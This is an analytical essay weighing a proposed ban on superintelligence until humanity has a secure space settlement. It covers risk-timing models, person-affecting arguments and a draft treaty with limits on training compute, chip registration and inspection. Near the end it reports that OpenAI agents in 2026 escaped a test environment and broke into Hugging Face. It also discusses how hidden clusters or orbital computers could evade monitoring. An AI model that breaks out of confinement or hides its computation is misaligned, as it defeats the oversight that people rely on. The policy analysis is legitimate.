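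Other considerations count against delay. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* warns that AI just short of superintelligence could make engineered disease and war more likely. A ban that allowed such AI would prolong the danger. The formula also treats the survival of a Martian settlement as a complete success, even if a hostile superintelligence controls Earth. But the settlers might never be able to use the rest of the Galaxy. If so, most of the future that matters on the impersonal view would still be lost.

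Valuing later years less than earlier ones has the same effect in the formula as a higher background risk. For someone who thinks h is 0.01% but also discounts the future by 0.09% a year, the first column of the table applies, because the two rates add up to 0.1%.

### Whether growth shortens the dangerous period

The calculation also assumes that background risk stays the same every year. In 2020 Aschenbrenner suggested that humanity may instead be in a temporary "time of perils", advanced enough to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to be willing to spend much on safety. In that case, faster economic growth would raise the risk at first but improve the chance of surviving in the long run, and even brief stagnation could do serious harm.

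In their later paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner start with a model in which the yearly risk of catastrophe depends only on how advanced technology is. Civilisation has to pass through each level of technology once. Each level adds its yearly risk multiplied by the years spent there, so moving faster reduces the total. If the yearly risk never falls towards zero, catastrophe is certain at any speed. Stopping also makes it certain, because people then live with the same risk forever. Returning the world to its condition in 1924 might lower the risk for a while, but humanity would have to get through the twentieth century's nuclear standoffs again.

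They argue that the risk might fall as people grow richer, because extra consumption then adds less to their lives and they have more to lose by dying, so a sensible government gives up more consumption for safety. The yearly risk rises and later falls, which they call an "existential risk Kuznets curve" after a similar curve that economists have proposed for pollution. In their simulation, the yearly risk is 0.1% today and begins to fall in about 25 years, and the chance of escaping every human-made catastrophe is about 65%. Jumping forward ten years in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, because humanity skips a decade of risk. By similar arithmetic, freezing all technology at today's level for a century would lower it by about six points.

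The proposal would delay only superintelligence, while Trammell and Aschenbrenner limit their result to changes of speed that affect every technology equally. They accept that encouraging vaccines while discouraging research that makes pathogens easier to engineer may do more good than speeding up or slowing down all technology. They also say their paper is not an argument against regulating dangerous technologies. Their result counts against a ban on superintelligence mainly if the ban also slows medicine, energy and the rest of the economy.

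It also has little bearing on transition risk. If a dangerous experiment is equally dangerous whenever people run it, running it sooner doesn't change the risk. Running many experiments at once could be more or less dangerous than running them in turn. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes a passage from the newest version of the paper, adding that if the risk rises more than proportionally with the pace of experiments, the safest pace is limited. That pace is still above zero as long as there is any background risk. In that version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the safest growth rate "may easily be high". But superintelligence is close to a single enormous experiment, so a high safe rate of growth in general doesn't imply that anyone should hurry to build it.

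A commenter on the forum thread *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* pointed out that Aschenbrenner's original graphs cover hundreds of years, while people who worry about AI usually think about the next 20 to 100. Over the first century of one graph, faster growth appears to make extinction more likely. The model adds up the risk over all time, so this doesn't refute it, but the wealth that is supposed to make people careful could arrive after superintelligence does.

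The case for delay depends heavily on whether background risk rises or falls. Suppose the transition risk is 10%, the wait lasts a century, and background risk starts at 0.1% a year. If the yearly risk falls by 2% a year, it adds up to about 4% over the century, and waiting is worthwhile if c is below 0.60. If it rises by 2% a year, it adds up to about 27%, and no settlement could justify the wait. Supporters of a long delay therefore need a reason to think the world will become safer during the delay.

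### Whether the risk will ever become very low

Thorstad doubts that it will. In *High risk, low reward*, he objects that Aschenbrenner's original model treats consumption as the source of danger, while people who expect a catastrophe mostly blame technologies such as machine learning and synthetic biology. He adds that safety technology can itself be dangerous, and that governments spend too little on preventing extinction because each country bears only part of the loss. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their later model, in which technology creates the danger, answers his criticism. They still assume that governments choose sensible policies, but concede that a severe and lasting failure to do so could reverse their conclusion.

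Thorstad also considers whether humanity might become wise enough to avoid destroying itself. One hope is that countries will unite and so take account of everyone a catastrophe would kill. But a government that already represents 5% of the world's people would care at most twenty times as much about extinction if it represented everyone. For India and China, which each have more than 15%, the increase would be less than sevenfold. Thorstad thinks the risk has to fall by a much larger factor.

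Space settlement fails for a different reason. It would protect humanity well against natural disasters, but the philosopher Toby Ord, whose estimates Thorstad uses, puts the existential risk from those at only one in 10,000 over the next century, compared with one in six for all existential risks together. Like Hassabis, Thorstad doubts that Mars would be out of reach of a superintelligence that controlled Earth. He also doubts that such a superintelligence would be "stymied by a few stubborn Martian colonists". He is equally dismissive of settlement as a protection against engineered disease, which is less fair, because the voyage would act as a quarantine.

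These doubts matter because a long future is valuable only if humanity is likely to live through it. If every century has the same value and carries the same risk r, the expected future is worth (1 − r)/r centuries. At a risk of 20% per century, that is four centuries, and cutting this century's risk by one percentage point adds only five years, far less than Bostrom's ten million. Even a one in 100 million chance of lasting a billion years requires the risk per century to fall to between one and two in a million. Thorstad points out that many people who want to reduce existential risk put it at 15 to 20% for this century.

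Reducing risk now regains much of its value if the dangerous period is brief and safety follows. If the risk is 20% a century for two centuries and 0.1% a century afterwards, reducing this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, is worth about 16 extra centuries. The same reduction is worth 2.8 centuries if the dangerous period lasts ten centuries, and only 0.1 if it lasts fifty.

Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI itself will end the dangerous period, because it raises too many questions for one paper. Binder assumes in the model that it will. The possibility is awkward for people who support a long delay because the future could be so large. The future is large enough to justify the delay only if something ends the danger, and the superintelligence they want to postpone is one of the leading candidates.

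If nothing ends the background risk, waiting adds no extra risk of that kind, because humanity would face the same risk after superintelligence as before it. But the future at stake is also much shorter. Suppose the background risk stays at 0.1% a year forever, so that humanity can expect to last about a thousand years, and again take a transition risk of 10% and c of 0.9. Launching now gives an expected 900 years of life with superintelligence. Waiting a century for the settlement gives about 95 years without superintelligence and 823 with it. The total is slightly longer with waiting, but launching now is the better choice if life with superintelligence would be more than about 24% better than life without it. The decision then depends on how good people expect life to be, and the astronomical numbers have no bearing on it.

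### Alien AI as a reason for haste

The economist Wim Naudé argues in *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that waiting exposes humanity to a neglected danger from alien superintelligence. If AI on Earth is likely to outgrow its makers and spread through the Galaxy, the same has probably happened elsewhere. Any advanced civilisation we meet is then likely to be an artificial superintelligence with no reason to share our interests. As a precaution, he recommends speeding up AI development and keeping the economy growing until humanity can build a superintelligence and expand into the Galaxy.

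One of Naudé's reasons for expecting hostility is the Dark Forest Hypothesis, named after a novel by Cixin Liu. Under this hypothesis, no civilisation can be sure what another intends, and a weak one might suddenly overtake a strong one, so the safe course is to destroy any civilisation one discovers. The attacker might not have to travel, because it could broadcast a program that takes over the computers of anybody who downloads it. Naudé's other reason is that resources are finite, so aliens that need more of them might want to take Earth before humans can expand.

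The first argument gives little reason to hurry. Naudé analyses it as a game in which Earth either broadcasts its presence or stays silent, and silence is the best choice. People could stay silent by switching off their transmitters. Building a superintelligence sooner might make matters worse, since the aliens are supposed to fear a sudden leap in technology. Naudé also thinks that other civilisations may be hundreds of millions of years ahead of us, in which case building it a century sooner would hardly help against them.

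The second argument identifies a real but very small disadvantage of delay. Naudé reports that some scientists think we may meet expanding civilisations within 500 million years. If a meeting were certain in that time and equally likely in every century, the chance of one during a century's delay would be one in five million, which is far too small to change any of the thresholds in the table.

Starting later would also leave humanity less space to claim before it met another civilization. If the first meeting is at least 200 million years away, the early end of Hanson and colleagues' estimate for our descendants, a century's delay would reduce the volume humanity could reach by at most about 1.5 parts per million. On the impersonal view, this loss still amounts to an enormous number of lives, but lowering the risk of extinction by a thousandth of a percentage point would save more.

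## What delay costs people alive now

On the person-affecting view, only how long and how well people alive today go on living matters, so nothing is lost if people who might have lived never exist. Most people alive today will be dead within a century if nothing changes, so a delay long enough to settle Mars could deprive nearly all of them of any benefit from superintelligence.

Bostrom works through the person-affecting view in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a 2026 working paper. He thinks building superintelligence is more like heart surgery than Russian roulette, to which some critics compare it. A healthy person who plays Russian roulette risks death for nothing, while a patient with advanced heart disease will probably die within months without surgery. The patient might die on the operating table, but could gain many years if the operation succeeds. Waiting might bring a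 better surgeon, but the patient might not live that long. Bostrom doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole of ethics, and in the paper's online discussion he calls it a possible component of a more plausible view.

### How much risk longer lives would justify

The average person alive today has about 40 years left. Bostrom supposes that superintelligence would develop treatments giving everyone the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries, which is about 0.07% a year. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. If launching superintelligence has a probability x of killing everyone immediately, launching now gives people more years than never launching when

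(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true if x is below about 97%.

The threshold falls to about 33% if people would live only 60 more years instead of 1,400. More generally, let m₀ be the yearly death rate without superintelligence and m₁ the rate after a successful launch, and let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of life before and after. Launching is better than never launching if

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀).

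If life after the launch were twice as good, the threshold would be 98.6% for 1,400 years and 66.7% for 60.

At a 10% risk, launching superintelligence now is better than never launching it if it adds more than about four and a half years to the average life, so this conclusion doesn't depend on people living 1,400 years. But supporters of delay propose launching later, so it is more useful to compare launching now with launching later.

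### The best time to launch

Bostrom next assumes that safety research reduces the risk by a fixed percentage each year, while people go on dying at 2.5% a year (one divided by 40). If the risk falls at a rate k, his model implies launching once it has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + k).

This is close to Binder's rule for the impersonal view, but it uses a person's yearly chance of dying instead of humanity's. If background risk is 0.1% a year, the person's chance is 25 times humanity's, so people who care only about their own survival should accept far more danger. If the risk from launching superintelligence falls by 10% a year, they should launch when it reaches about 19%, while under Binder's rule humanity would wait until it reached about 1%. Binder called this rather worrying in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*.

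The table gives a selection of the waits that Bostrom calculates.

| Yearly fall in risk | Starts at 20% | Starts at 50% | Starts at 80% | Starts at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | None | None |
| 0.1% | None | None | None | 16.9 years |
| 1% | None | None | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
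| 99% | 10 months | 12 months | 1.1 years | 1.1 years |

The paper gives 14.3 years where the table has 31.4. A commenter who rebuilt the model found the mistake, and the formula confirms the correction.

Very fast and very slow progress in safety research both favour an early launch. If the risk halves every year, a few years are enough to remove most of it. If it falls by only 0.1% a year, waiting hardly makes the launch safer, while 2.5% of people die each year before it happens. The longest waits are justified when progress is fast enough to be worth waiting for but slow enough to take decades.

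Bostrom's model exaggerates how many people would die during a short wait. It gives everyone a 2.5% chance of dying in any year, which would mean 200 million deaths a year among eight billion people. About 62 million people actually die each year, and many people are young and unlikely to die soon. This matters at moderate levels of risk. With Bostrom's death rate, a 10% risk would have to fall by about 20% a year to justify any wait, compared with about 6% a year with the actual rate.

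### Discounting, better lives and priority for the worse off

Bostrom then adds other considerations one at a time. With a discount rate of 3% a year, the distant centuries of a long life count for very little. People then have less to gain from a successful launch but nearly as much to lose from a failed one, so they should wait longer. If life after the launch would also be twice as good, they lose more by waiting, so the best wait is shorter. Finally, he accounts for extra years being worth less to someone who already expects many. Few people would toss a coin between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately, and this reluctance favours more caution.

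| What the model includes | 20% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 1% a year | 80% risk, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years | None | 14.3 years |
| Discounting added | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years | 75.8 years |
| Better life added | None | 6.7 years | None | 27.1 years |
| Diminishing value of years added | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years | 31.7 years |

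Even in the last version of the model, someone who starts with a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year would wait 8.4 years and then launch with about a 21% chance of killing everybody.

The timing of the pause also matters, because Bostrom assumes that safety improves fastest once developers have a system to study. In one scenario where such a system already exists, the best pause is about 16 months if the risk starts at 20% or 50%, and about six years if it starts at 80%. If the system is still ten years away, the best course in his model is to build it as fast as possible and then pause, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A ban on building the system until a settlement was ready would instead put the delay before developers had a system to study, when he assumes safety improves more slowly.

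Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worse off would make the best delay even shorter, though he doesn't calculate by how much. People who are old, ill or poor have less to lose if a launch of superintelligence goes wrong, and many of them wouldn't live to see a safer one. He reports that people in poorer countries have fewer years left on average, even though their populations are younger.

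A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the death rate that Bostrom expects people to have after a successful launch of superintelligence, so until they are older, they lose almost nothing by waiting for any safety progress. An 80-year-old may have only a few years left to benefit, so no single launch date suits both.

One way to give priority to the young is to hold that dying before about 70 is bad but living far beyond it is not much better. Bostrom grants that this view would make the best delay significantly longer. He rejects the view because old age now usually brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value the time they have left,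 but it doesn't measure how much anyone would value a thousand more years.

### What a fifty-year wait would cost

About 170,000 people die every day. At that rate, about 3.1 billion people would die during a fifty-year wait, and the number would probably be higher because the world's population is ageing. Some of them would be born during the wait, and may not count on a strict person-affecting view.

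Superintelligence could not prevent all of these deaths, and its treatments would take time to reach everyone. The table gives rough estimates for a world of eight billion people with a steady number of deaths each year. The last column shows the risk at which launching now would be expected to cause as many deaths over the fifty years as it prevented.

| What a successful superintelligence achieves | Deaths prevented in fifty years | Break-even risk |
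|---|---|---|
| Everyone has the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old immediately | 2.8 billion | 37% |
| The same, but only after 15 years | 2.0 billion | 29% |
| 30% fewer deaths, starting after 15 years | 0.7 billion | 12% |

These estimates leave out the transition risk that would remain after fifty years, which makes waiting look better than it is. But they also count all deaths equally, regardless of age, although a catastrophe would kill children with most of their lives ahead of them. And ordinary medical progress would prevent some of the deaths attributed to delay.

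On the person-affecting view, settling space adds almost nothing to the case for waiting. A million people on Mars would be one in 8,000 of the eight billion alive, so even if no AI could ever reach them, the settlement would reduce the expected deaths from an AI catastrophe by only about that fraction. Settlement matters much more on the impersonal view, because a million survivors could preserve the whole of humanity's future.

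The benefit of waiting therefore has to come from safety research. Even if waiting made superintelligence perfectly safe, a 24-year wait would be better than launching now only if the risk today were above about 44%, according to Bostrom's simpler timing model. The threshold rises to about 69% for a 50-year wait and 89% for a century. Using people's real ages would lower the first two figures, because fewer people would die early in the wait, but raise the last one, because almost nobody alive today would live another century.

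### How much depends on longer lives

*The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024) shows that the answer can be very different if superintelligence makes people richer without lengthening their lives. In its thought experiment, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but has a one-off chance of killing everyone. The risk worth taking depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

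Jones (2025) finds that a one-in-three risk of extinction can be worth taking if every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. Economists call this logarithmic utility. It corresponds to γ = 1, where γ measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls. If γ is 2, the part of well-being that depends on consumption c is −1/c. Going from 1 to 2 units then adds 0.5, going from 2 to 4 adds 0.25, and all further growth adds at most another 0.25. Jones puts the maximum acceptable risk at 2% or less when γ is 2 or 3, because people who already live well would gain little from a fourth television but lose everything by dying. According to Jones, this caution can hold even if AI makes growth explosive.

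But the forum post *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x-risk vs. growth* points out that the 2% figure leaves out any deaths AI might prevent. Jones acknowledges that such rapid growth could also bring a cure for cancer, and the acceptable risk rises markedly if AI brings larger benefits. Jones's 2% and Bostrom's 97% therefore differ largely because they are based on different benefits from AI, only goods in Jones's case and centuries of extra life in Bostrom's.

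The best launch date also depends on how many years of life superintelligence would add. Suppose the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year. If people would gain 1,400 years, the best wait under Bostrom's simpler timing model is eight months. If they would gain 60, it is about eleven years, by which time the risk is about 6%. Someone who expects better medicine but no cure for ageing should therefore accept a much longer delay.

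Commenters on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also doubted that people want such long lives or would all get them. One said that societies give extreme longevity almost no priority and often see wanting it as selfish. That may be because nobody can offer it yet. Another asked what would happen if only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires lived 1,400 years. Average remaining life would rise from 40 years to about 40.0005, which would justify a risk of only about one in 80,000.

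Sharing the treatments somewhat more widely doesn't fully answer the objection about access. If one person in ten received them, the average would rise to 176 years, and a 77% risk of killing everyone would be acceptable under the simple model. The other nine would face that risk and gain nothing, which the average doesn't reflect.

The models also leave out fates worse than death. One commenter worried that a few powerful people might use AI they controlled to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Another replied that servants would have no economic use once machines did everything better, and the first answered that some people enjoy dominating others. If a life of servitude were as bad as the successful outcome is good, and lasted as long, each percentage point of servitude risk would count as much as two points of extinction risk.

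### Existing people who care about the future

A person-affecting view needn't assume that people are selfish. Jan Kulveit objected in the discussion that people want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, and that counting years of healthy life leaves out both. Bostrom does consider family ties, but he thinks they roughly cancel out, because grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake and grandchildren may want an earlier one for their grandparents' sake. That reply doesn't address the wish for humanity to continue.

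Another commenter argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's survival on a small chance of immortality. Earlier generations never had that option, but if they had, a 95% chance of extinction would have been acceptable under the simple model, even if everyone then alive expected humanity to flourish for millions of years without the gamble.

A defender of the paper and a critic disagreed about how strongly people care whether humanity has a future. The defender pointed to falling birth rates and to a survey by Schubert and colleagues, in which people did not find extinction uniquely bad when asked in the plainest way. The critic replied that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether there are any.

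Bostrom's short waits depend on people giving almost no weight to future generations. One commenter reran the simpler timing model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of those generations. With a risk that starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the wait grew from eight months to eleven years. Life expectancy fell from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch fell from about 19% to 6%. People willing to give up half their life expectancy would wait at least 28 years in every case the commenter tried.

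### Whether anyone may take the gamble for everyone

The mathematician Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising bridge. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing the driver, the passenger and two members of the passenger's family. The passenger declines. The patient in Bostrom's surgery analogy has a fatal illness, and so has far more to gain than the passenger. But that patient chooses only for themselves, while whoever launches superintelligence would be choosing for everyone.

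Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, criticises Bostrom for not discussing consent. He accepts that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, and asks instead for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom answered a similar objection from Kulveit by arguing that someone can work out how a choice would affect people's interests without claiming that they should be the one to make it.

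Bostrom's answer is reasonable, and his paper explicitly makes no policy recommendation. But people who will die during a delay haven't consented to it either. A worldwide vote would at least let them weigh their own chances against everyone else's. It wouldn't settle how much risk a majority may impose on a minority, and young children, who have the most years to lose, couldn't vote.

In a footnote to the paper, Bostrom notes that x could stand for either the chance that a launch kills everyone or the share of people it is expected to kill. A commenter pointed out that, on the second reading, killing about 97% of people would be acceptable under the simple model if the other 3% gained about 1,400 years each. Almost everyone would find this monstrous, yet it is arguably better than a 97% chance that everyone dies, because the survivors could have descendants.

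Bostrom replied that the model shows only when life expectancy rises, not that such a risk is acceptable. He added that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from allowing technological progress to continue, and would leave people with much more unequal lives. These differences are real, and they mean that a gain in average life expectancy can't by itself justify a launch.

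### Saving people without superintelligence

In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, a supplement written with Soares, Yudkowsky argues that delay would not increase deaths overall, because a superintelligence built in haste would kill the people it was meant to save. He and Soares propose speeding up medical research, including work on gene therapy and cancer vaccines, with help from narrow AI. For people who would die before the cures arrived, they recommend preserving the brain until medicine could revive it. They claim that brain preservation offers better odds than a rogue superintelligence, but give no figures.

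Whether it does depends mostly on the transition risk. Let b be the chance that someone who dies during the delay could be preserved and later revived, provided that superintelligence eventually goes well. With p and q again as the transition risk now and after the delay, preservation gives that person better odds than launching now if

b × (1 − q) > 1 − p.

For people who would die during a delay, preservation has to work often enough to match their chance of surviving superintelligence built now. If the risk of catastrophe is 95% now and 5% after the delay, preservation has to work only about one time in nineteen. If the risk is 10% now and 1% later, it has to work about 91% of the time. Yudkowsky and Soares think catastrophe is close to certain if superintelligence is built now, so even an unreliable method looks attractive to them. Someone who puts that risk at 10% would need far more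 confidence in a procedure nobody has ever reversed.

Bostrom thinks there is a somewhat decent chance that current methods preserve enough of the brain, but points out that hardly anyone uses them. Preservation also cuts people off from their friends and families, perhaps for decades. For preservation to replace what superintelligence might do, it would have to be available to most of the 170,000 people who die each day, and somebody would have to keep their brains safe throughout the delay.

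Better treatments for ageing would meet less resistance and would greatly change the timing. Bostrom models a world in which, by the time developers have the system, ordinary deaths have already fallen to the rate he expects after a successful launch. In one scenario with a low discount rate, the recommended pause is then about 15 years if the risk is 50% and 34 years if it is 80%. A commenter complained that he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. This omission matters because the case for haste weakens with every year that medicine adds to people's lives without superintelligence.

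## How a delay could be agreed, kept and ended

A delay until a settlement beyond Earth is secure would last decades and possibly centuries. Throughout that time, every government and company would have to refrain from building superintelligence, including those that expected to gain the most. Four researchers at MIRI have drafted a treaty to halt the development of superintelligence until it can be built safely, which they think might take decades (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). Their conditions for ending the halt concern safety, not settlement, but a delay for settlement would need much the same rules.

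### What the draft treaty would ban

Nobody can reliably predict an AI's abilities before it is trained, so the draft limits how much computation developers may use, measured in FLOPs (single arithmetic operations).

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it, and developers may use only listed methods |
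| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an older model, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

The ban starts at a fairly low level. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. People could keep using the 50 to 100 models that had already exceeded the limit by mid-2025, and officials could exempt safe uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

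The draft also encourages research on robots for specific tasks. Engineers could therefore still develop much of the AI that a space settlement needs, though probably not AI general enough for robots to do nearly every job there.

### Finding the chips and watching the researchers

Large training runs need thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive and hard to hide. Under the draft, anyone whose chips have more combined computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to keep them in a declared facility. Governments would have 120 days to find and register these clusters. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and would take about a week to reach the draft's lower limit on training computation and two years to reach the upper one.

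Inspectors would then check what the chips were doing, with help from cameras and power meters. They could also require slow connections between chips, because training an AI with 2025 methods needs much faster connections than running a finished one. New chips would be easier to track because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print them.

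Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect clusters below 100 to be difficult to find. A hidden cluster of 1,000 could reach the upper limit in about 12 days. A run a hundred times larger would take the same cluster more than three years, giving other governments more time to discover it.

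Limits on computation also become less effective as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued for ten years, 16 H100s could do in about 18 minutes what takes them two years today. The draft therefore bans research that would make general AI more capable or cheaper to train, as well as research on better AI chips. Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" but see no alternative.

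By one estimate, only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research. Governments could interview them, keep track of where they work, protect whistleblowers and place auditors in some organisations. This might work for a decade or two, but a delay lasting until humanity has settled beyond Earth could outlast all of the original researchers. Even if secret or accidental progress made training only 10% more efficient each year, a training run that takes 16 H100s two years today would take them little more than an hour after a century. At 1% a year, it would take about nine months. A century-long ban would therefore have to stop research almost completely.

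### Who would enforce it, and at what cost

The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council, which could admit other countries later. Each could veto the decisions of a technical body that adjusts the limits. Members would deny AI chips to countries that refused to join. If someone tried to build superintelligence, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could then disrupt the project by other means.

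Scher and colleagues think a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. They think a pause by both the United States and China, without enforcement elsewhere, might gain a couple of years. They conclude that the pause has to cover the whole world.

They concede that the treaty would give up useful AI, end the American lead, cost industry and investors money, and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. A government could also abuse its new powers to monitor computers and researchers. As of mid-2025 they saw no political will for such a treaty, so they suggest starting with smaller steps that build trust.

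The draft may already need tighter controls than it did in 2025. It concentrates on training because the models of August 2025 didn't seem capable enough to advance AI research much by themselves. By June 2026, Anthropic said the human role was narrowing at every step of AI development, according to Channels TV's *Anthropic Calls For Pause Of Global AI Development* (2026). If existing models can do much of the research, inspectors would also have to monitor what people use them for. Scher and colleagues warned that this would be more invasive and might be impossible.

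### When the delay would end

Scher and colleagues report that a public statement in October 2025 called for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public strongly supports building it and scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and control it. Tens of thousands of people signed the statement. Under the delay proposal, the ban would instead last until humanity's expansion beyond Earth is secure.

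| Condition | Can outsiders verify it? | Could it hold while AI is unsafe? | Reason to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus on safety | In part, by surveying experts | Yes, if the experts are wrong | Governments could put pressure on scientists or hide bad results |
| Strong public support | Yes, where people can answer polls freely | Yes, if people are misinformed or impatient | Governments and companies could use propaganda |
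| Secure expansion | Mostly, by inspecting the settlement | Yes, because a settlement doesn't make AI safer | Banned AI could speed up settlement, and rivals may control the end date |

Secure expansion is the easiest of these conditions to verify, because inspectors can count people, supplies and spare parts. Scientific consensus is harder to establish, since somebody has to decide who counts as an expert and how much dissent to allow. The experts would also be judging a machine that nobody had built. Polls are easy to run, but a worldwide ban would need a rule for countries whose citizens disagreed, and for those where people can't safely say what they think.

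But only scientific consensus directly concerns whether superintelligence would be safe. Settlers could meet every condition for secure expansion while AI researchers had learned nothing about controlling a superintelligence. Researchers might also solve that problem decades before the settlement was ready, and people would then keep waiting for a technology that was already safe. Requiring both conditions would prevent the release of an unsafe superintelligence, but the delay would last until the slower condition was met.

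Tying the end of the ban to settlement could also make the treaty less stable. If American companies were far ahead in spaceflight, the United States could largely decide when the race for superintelligence resumed, and China would have reason to prepare in secret or to dispute that the settlement was independent. A safety condition gives rivals less to fight over, because they can share safety research and all benefit from it. Still, a government that wanted the ban to end could exaggerate what the research had shown.

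Scher and colleagues suggest stricter safety tests than a general consensus. They want researchers to have spent years successfully solving problems in alignment, the task of making an AI's goals match what people want. They also want strong controls on misuse and a single development project that the whole world can monitor. World leaders might add conditions about unemployment or concentrated power. Each added condition would make a premature launch less likely, but would give governments another reason never to end the ban.

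### How a delay could fail

A secret project would be most tempting to a government that expected superintelligence to bring decisive power. Rendall and colleagues point out that some writers think whoever builds it first could take over the world, and that this possibility alone could start an arms race. They don't think China is racing to build superintelligence yet, so a treaty may be easier to negotiate now than after a race has begun.

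A longer ban needs better enforcement. If there were a 1% chance each year that someone defeated the ban, it would have a 79% chance of lasting 24 years, the delay implied by Musk's 2024 timetable for Mars. It would have a 37% chance of lasting a century and a 14% chance of lasting 196 years. For at least a 50% chance of lasting a century, the yearly risk would have to be below 0.7%.

Past treaties show that rivals can accept intrusive inspections. Scher and colleagues cite the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which allowed thirteen years of inspections at former missile sites. But that treaty ended in 2019, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 ended in 1936. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has lasted since 1970 and has 191 members, yet India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have acquired nuclear weapons outside it. The world has survived those failures, but Scher and colleagues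 think a ban on superintelligence must not fail even once.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* lists many other ways a pause could backfire. One is a hardware overhang, in which chips accumulate during the pause and make a sudden leap possible when it ends. Better training methods would make the leap larger. Suppose a five-year pause stops large training runs, but training becomes three times as efficient each year and the stock of AI chips doubles each year. The largest possible run would then be about 7,800 times as effective as before, and nobody would have experience with the systems in between. The draft treaty reduces this danger by banning research into better training methods and allowing limits on chip production, but these measures require much tighter control than a ban on training alone.

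An incomplete pause could leave AI development to less careful people, working in secret or in countries that refused to cooperate. An exemption for national security could move the work into military laboratories, where Bostrom expects less openness and perhaps less competent safety work. The draft treaty would only partly prevent this, because it allows foreign inspectors less access to sensitive facilities. Armies might refuse to join without that concession, but it would also give a secret project an obvious place to hide.

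Bostrom also fears that the power needed to enforce a ban could push the world towards totalitarian rule. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because a company that built a controllable superintelligence might leave perhaps one to ten people in charge of it. The comparison is fair if such a superintelligence is close, but weaker for a century-long delay, because several generations of officials would have the chance to abuse their powers.

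A temporary ban might also never end. Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to stepping into cold water, which a swimmer can always put off for another minute. Even if everyone is rational, each generation of leaders may be healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades. The draft treaty makes an endless ban more likely, because its Council can act only if all members agree. This rule stops one government from loosening the limits too early, but it would also let one government keep them forever, unless the others left the treaty. A ban that lapsed unless members renewed it would avoid this problem, but it could collapse at every renewal.

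### A short pause just before deployment

Bostrom prefers a short pause once developers have a system capable of becoming superintelligent, but before they scale it up fully or release it widely. His models of life expectancy support this timing. He thinks the pause carries the least risk of side effects if a developer with a lead uses that lead to take extra precautions. Such a pause needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. In early 2026, however, he judged that any such lead was only a few months.

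Bostrom suggests that if American and Chinese developers were equally advanced, both governments could suspend large training runs for a fixed period. Inspectors would only have to check that the biggest computing centres were idle, which is far easier than monitoring every researcher and small cluster. Such an agreement might be achievable even if a ban lasting decades is not.

Scher and colleagues object that nobody can tell in advance which training run will produce a dangerous system. Waiting until the last moment might mean stopping too late, and by then there would be more chips to find. Bostrom's plan also requires researchers to keep a very capable system confined while they study it. The Israeli news site Ynet reports in Hebrew that in 2026 OpenAI's agents left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software. The incident is evidence that developers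 can't take confinement for granted, although those agents were not superintelligent and better security might have stopped them.

Neither a short pause nor a long ban helps the delay proposal much. A pause of months or a few years would end long before a settlement could survive without Earth's support. A ban that began early enough and lasted long enough for settlement would be the kind Bostrom considers most likely to become permanent.

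### Computers and settlements in space

The draft treaty assumes that inspectors can travel to the chips. Scher and colleagues suggest, for example, that inspectors should be able to get from an international airport to any large cluster within 12 hours. Inspectors could not reach computers in orbit. SpaceX plans to launch satellites that share computing power. A million satellites, each carrying the equivalent of 15 H100s, just below the limit for one cluster, would together have the computing power of 15 million H100s. The treaty's limit would still apply to them, because the draft counts chips that work together as a single cluster, but inspectors on the ground would have trouble checking what the satellites were doing.

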